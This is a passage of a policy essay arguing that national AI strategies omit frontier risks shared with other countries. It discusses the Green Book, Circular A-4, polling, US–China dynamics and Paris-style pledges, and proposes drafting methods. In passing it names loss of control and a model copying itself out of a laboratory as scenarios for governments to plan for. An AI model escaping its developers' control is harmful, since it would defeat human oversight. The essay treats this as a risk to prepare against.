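Miles's law is a saying in public administration that where you stand depends on where you sit. An official whose ministry is responsible for investment will tend to leave frontier risk to somebody else. Matt Clifford had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, so he can't have left catastrophic harm out of Britain's 2025 plan through ignorance.

The methods officials use to compare policies can also exclude effects on foreigners. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow for major spending proposals and new regulations, defines a proposal's social value as "the value it brings to residents of the United Kingdom". Under that definition, if a British subsidy helped a company release a model that criminals used in Kenya, the harm to Kenyans would not count against the subsidy.

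US policy on whether agencies should count a regulation's effects abroad has gone back and forth. Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analyzing regulations, told agencies to consider domestic effects rather than global ones, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*. A version issued in November 2023 let them include some effects on foreigners abroad, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* explains. The Trump administration replaced that version with the 2003 text in early 2025, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025).

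Even a strictly national calculation can include how other countries respond. The economist Viscusi (2025) argues in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that American analysis should put benefits to the United States first. But he adds that if American climate policy leads other countries to act, the value of their action to Americans is also a domestic benefit. In the earlier example of ten countries, a country that holds back gives up a net gain of 3 but avoids an expected loss of 2 for every other country that holds back in response, so it is better off if at least two others do.

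Counting only effects on a country's own residents better explains why a plan would omit spillovers to other countries than why it would omit shared risks. A disaster that kills people everywhere also kills British residents, so a Green Book analysis would have to count those British deaths. The British and American rules also cover spending and regulation rather than strategies, so at most they show what habits drafters may bring to a strategy.

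### A rival's reaction is hard to forecast

A drafter can look up how many chips China makes, but has to guess what Beijing would do if Washington tightened export controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. A ministry that publishes a forecast of its rival's reaction invites other ministries to dispute it, and can avoid that dispute by assuming the rival won't react.

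Research on misperception suggests that the resulting errors tend to go in the same direction. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that leaders tend to see a rival's behavior as more planned and unified than it is, and to underestimate how threatening their own behavior looks. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, whose work Abiri cites, later argued that many common biases favor hawkish choices.

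American views of China may be an example. Many people in Washington believe that Beijing is racing toward artificial general intelligence. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's AI Plus initiative never mentions artificial general intelligence, and that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a serious state-led attempt would require. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though a secret project could prove them wrong.

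Treating a rival's behavior as fixed does no harm if the rival would act the same way anyway. China, for example, wanted its own chips years before the first broad American export controls. But some evidence suggests that Beijing does respond to Washington. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. American statements turned lastingly adversarial in March 2018 and Chinese ones in May 2019. Confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese stance later, but China's own nationalist language and its talk of its strength and interests did not.

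This is a study of words, so it can't show whether Chinese laboratories sped up. Both sides may also have been reacting to the tariffs of those years. Still, the study is a reason to doubt any plan in which China behaves the same way whatever the United States does.

### A public text can weaken a negotiator

A government that publishes the terms on which it would slow down AI development gives its rival a starting point for bargaining. Companies already keep their safety commitments vague to preserve bargaining power with regulators and competitors, according to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). Governments have the same motive, and they also have to consider the reaction at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a 2026 panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese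 AI governance officials".

Voters seem much less hostile to caution than this episode suggests:

| Poll | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Gallup, US adults** | 80% would keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 9% would develop it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules |
| **Fox News, US voters, December 2025** | About 80% want careful development | About 20% want rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China |

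Balara (2025) reported the Fox News results. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a blunter question about stricter rules that might let China take the lead. A majority still chose the rules, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

But public support for AI rules does not always extend to international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. In five of the countries, people also preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were China and the United States, the two countries that an international agreement on frontier AI needs most. People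 in China preferred national rules, and people in the United States had no clear preference.

Many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Many voters could see a president's offer to slow down as giving up a race the country was already losing.

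Tough wording also makes diplomacy harder. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the American plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### A small country can't solve the problem alone

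Officials in a country with no frontier AI laboratory, and little influence over the countries that have one, may see no point in planning for an accident at such a laboratory. They can also free-ride on larger countries' efforts. In the 1960s, the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this kind of free-riding in NATO, where large members paid more than their share of the common defense and small ones relied on them.

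This does not seem to be the main cause, because the largest powers have the most influence and the most to lose, yet they do not write the most about shared frontier risk. The American plan describes no danger that the United States shares with China, whereas Japan's second plan and Singapore's policies devote more space to safety. Finland and Norway, which have about eleven million people between them, launched the September call for control of frontier models.

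How much a small country can achieve depends on the kind of public good. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some goods depend on everyone's total effort, some on the weakest contributor and some on the best one. Keeping dangerous models inside laboratories depends on the weakest contributor, because one careless developer can undo the caution of all the others. A country where no one develops such models can add little. Finding a better method for controlling AI depends on the best contributor, since only one team has to succeed. Canada and Germany cannot restrain a laboratory in California, but they can fund such a team, as they have with LawZero.

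### Frontier risk doesn't fit a budget or an election

British departments have to set objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. Opening two data centers by 2029 meets these criteria, and a minister can open them before an election, but making it less likely that a foreign laboratory loses control of a model doesn't qualify because nobody can measure that likelihood.

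*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that if leaders see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and disaster as something that may happen later, they may act to prevent falling behind. Rendall and colleagues likewise think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

Uncertainty also makes joint action harder. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate change, in which players can avoid a catastrophe if together they pay enough into a common fund. When the players don't know exactly how much is enough, contributions collapse because each player expects the others to hold back. This happens even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI involves similar uncertainty, since nobody knows which capability would be the dangerous one.

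The fact that a risk is years away is a weaker reason to leave it out of a plan than it seems. At 7% a year, the higher of the two discount rates in Circular A-4, a loss ten years away still counts for about half as much as the same loss today. Governments also set targets years ahead. Canada has an adoption goal for 2034, and Germany has a target date of 2030, after its current parliament ends. Finally, a government can measure its response to a risk without measuring the risk itself. For example, a promise to exchange incident reports with three other countries by 2028 would satisfy the Green Book's test.

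### The race is a familiar story

In an early critique, *Why working together is the only way to reap the benefits*, Esposito and Tse observed that governments assumed the first country to finish the AI race would capture most of AI's value. They thought this was probably right, but doubted that purely national programs were a wise response, partly because all the programs were competing for the same few experts.

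The press also described AI as a competition between countries. CSET searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI: international competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. By 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. But more than 95% of articles about AI companies used none of the four, and many were financial reports. At least in those years, politicians could still have described AI in other ways.

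American politicians use the AI race to argue for a wide range of policies. According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026), Republicans cite it in favor of lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power, while Democrats cite it against the administration's chip sales to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

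Companies also invoke competition with China to support their policy positions. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on what became America's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. Both examples come from Transformer, whose main funder is not neutral because it also funds work on catastrophic risks. Abiri thinks the belief that safety rules make a country lose the race persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

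A story about rivalry can still include shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty while competing with each other. So the race story may explain why drafters start with competition, but not why they leave out shared risks.

### How climate pledges tied national plans to a shared goal

Climate policy once had a similar problem, because each country gains from burning fuel while the warming harms everyone. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every government still writes its own plan, but the plan must work toward a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Governments have no legal duty to meet their own targets, but they must submit a pledge every five years, report their emissions in a shared format and take part in a joint review of whether the pledges are enough to meet the goal.

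This arrangement deals with several of the six causes. A ministry that cares only about growth must still fill in the form. A pledge has a date and a number, so it can be included in a budget. Small countries had less reason to fear acting alone, because the agreement took effect only once at least 55 countries with at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. The United States and China announced their targets together in November 2014, a year before the Paris conference, which made it easier for each to tell its own public that the other was acting too.

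AI is a harder case:

| | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **What to measure** | Tons of carbon dioxide, which outsiders can estimate from fuel use | No agreed unit of danger. Computing power is a rough guide that better algorithms make less reliable. |
| **What protection depends on** | Mostly the total of everyone's cuts | Often the least careful developer |
| **Who matters most** | Dozens of large emitters | A few companies, mostly in two rival countries |
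| **Speed** | Decades, so a five-year cycle can work | Months, so a five-year-old pledge would be useless |

The most serious difference between AI safety and climate policy is how much depends on the least careful developer. The world warms slightly more if a country misses its climate pledge by a tenth, but one laboratory in ten ignoring a safety limit may be enough to cause the accident the limit was supposed to prevent.

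The Paris climate agreement has not worked especially well. The pledges still add up to more warming than its goal allows, and the United States has left it twice. But AI strategies could borrow its format. Each could include a short chapter, in the same form and updated every year, on what the government is doing about the dangers from frontier AI that it shares with other countries. Readers could then at least see which governments had left the chapter blank.

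### Is this a systematic bias?

The omissions are a systematic bias if governments tend to leave out the same shared risks for reasons unrelated to how dangerous those risks are. There are three objections to the claim that they do.

Governments may coordinate on shared risks in other documents. Britain leaves frontier risk to a specialist institute, and several governments with inward-looking plans signed the autumn declarations. Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, examined 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, and concluded that their approaches complement one another. But the five areas they consider most promising for cooperation, chosen partly because they raise fewer security concerns, are farming, education, cybersecurity, the environment and healthcare, and do not include control of frontier models. A separate document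 also helps only if it affects the growth plan. For example, officials planning data centers need to know if a treaty might one day require a pause.

Perhaps drafters have rightly concluded that their rivals won't cooperate. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they favored slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. However, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and identified risks and remedies on which the two countries' positions overlap. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that cooperation can rest on the few outcomes that would be catastrophic for all the powers.

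A government that had made this judgment could say so and give its reasons, as the 2021 American commission did when it opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Readers could then weigh those reasons. The 2025 plan gives none. Fourteen months after publishing it, the White House agreed with Beijing to set up an incident channel, so if the drafters had silently judged that China would never agree to anything of the kind, they were wrong.

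The third objection, that some strategies do address shared risk, most weakens a strong version of the claim. China's 2017 plan, Britain's 2021 strategy and Japan's second plan all mention shared risk, and national officials with ordinary mandates wrote all three. Governments also change their emphasis faster than the slower causes change. Ministries, election cycles and accounting rules were much the same in 2025 as in 2023, but an article in Lawfare describes how liberal democracies turned from AI's risks to its benefits in 2025. The article attributes this mainly to the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's record of success.

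These causes make shared risks easy to leave out of a national plan, but a minister who wants to include them still can.

### Drafting methods that would bring other countries in

Every strategy assumes something about what other countries will do. Drafters could write those assumptions down next to the signs that would prove them wrong. In this made-up example, a government is planning around a rival, Country B.

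| Assumption | Sign that it is wrong | What we would then do |
|---|---|---|
| If we restrict chip sales, B will need eight years to replace them. | B's own chips run half of its large data centers within three years. | Review whether the controls still slow B down. |
| B won't accept inspections of training runs. | B offers inspections, even limited ones. | Open talks within 60 days. |
| If we publish our safety tests, B's laboratories will use them. | After a year, none has. | Offer to write the tests jointly. |

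This would correct the tendency to treat rivals' behavior as fixed, and it would make it possible to check the claim that countries are in an AI race. A government could keep the most sensitive rows secret and still benefit from writing them.

Before publishing a plan, officials could ask a separate team to respond to it as the Chinese or US government would. President Eisenhower did something similar in 1953, when three teams developed competing strategies toward the Soviet Union and argued for them in front of his senior officials. Simulation games about AI already exist, but none of the national AI plans compared here reports the results of such an exercise. The players may guess wrong, but a team that has to argue for China's next move will notice if the plan has left it out.

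Mengesha proposes a more permanent version, in which a public authority would keep a list of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis, and those who failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. The proposal is for actors within a country's reach, but allied governments could file similar plans with one another, without the bond.

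Conditional commitments help a government that fears looking weak, because it gives up nothing unless others act. In climate policy, the EU promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 and offered to make that 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts. It never judged the condition met and kept the 20% target. The EU therefore gave up little by making the offer, but the case also shows that a condition can be too vague or too demanding to change what other countries do.

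A government may refuse a pause because it fears the pause will never end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that companies rework their current rules, which set out what is necessary before they release a model, to state what would be sufficient for development to continue under an agreement. It also proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks worry them and which remedies look promising.

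Within a government, drafting with others means having the foreign ministry and the AI safety institute help write the growth plan, so that someone involved is responsible for what happens abroad. A treasury could also help by counting damage to other countries. In 2009, the Obama administration began including worldwide damage in its estimates of the cost of carbon emissions, despite Circular A-4's domestic focus.

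The EU's 2018 plan is the best-developed case of joint AI planning between governments, but it relied on common institutions and a common budget, which the United States and China don't have. The two countries could still write one page together on what counts as an incident and who calls whom, and each attach it to its own plan.
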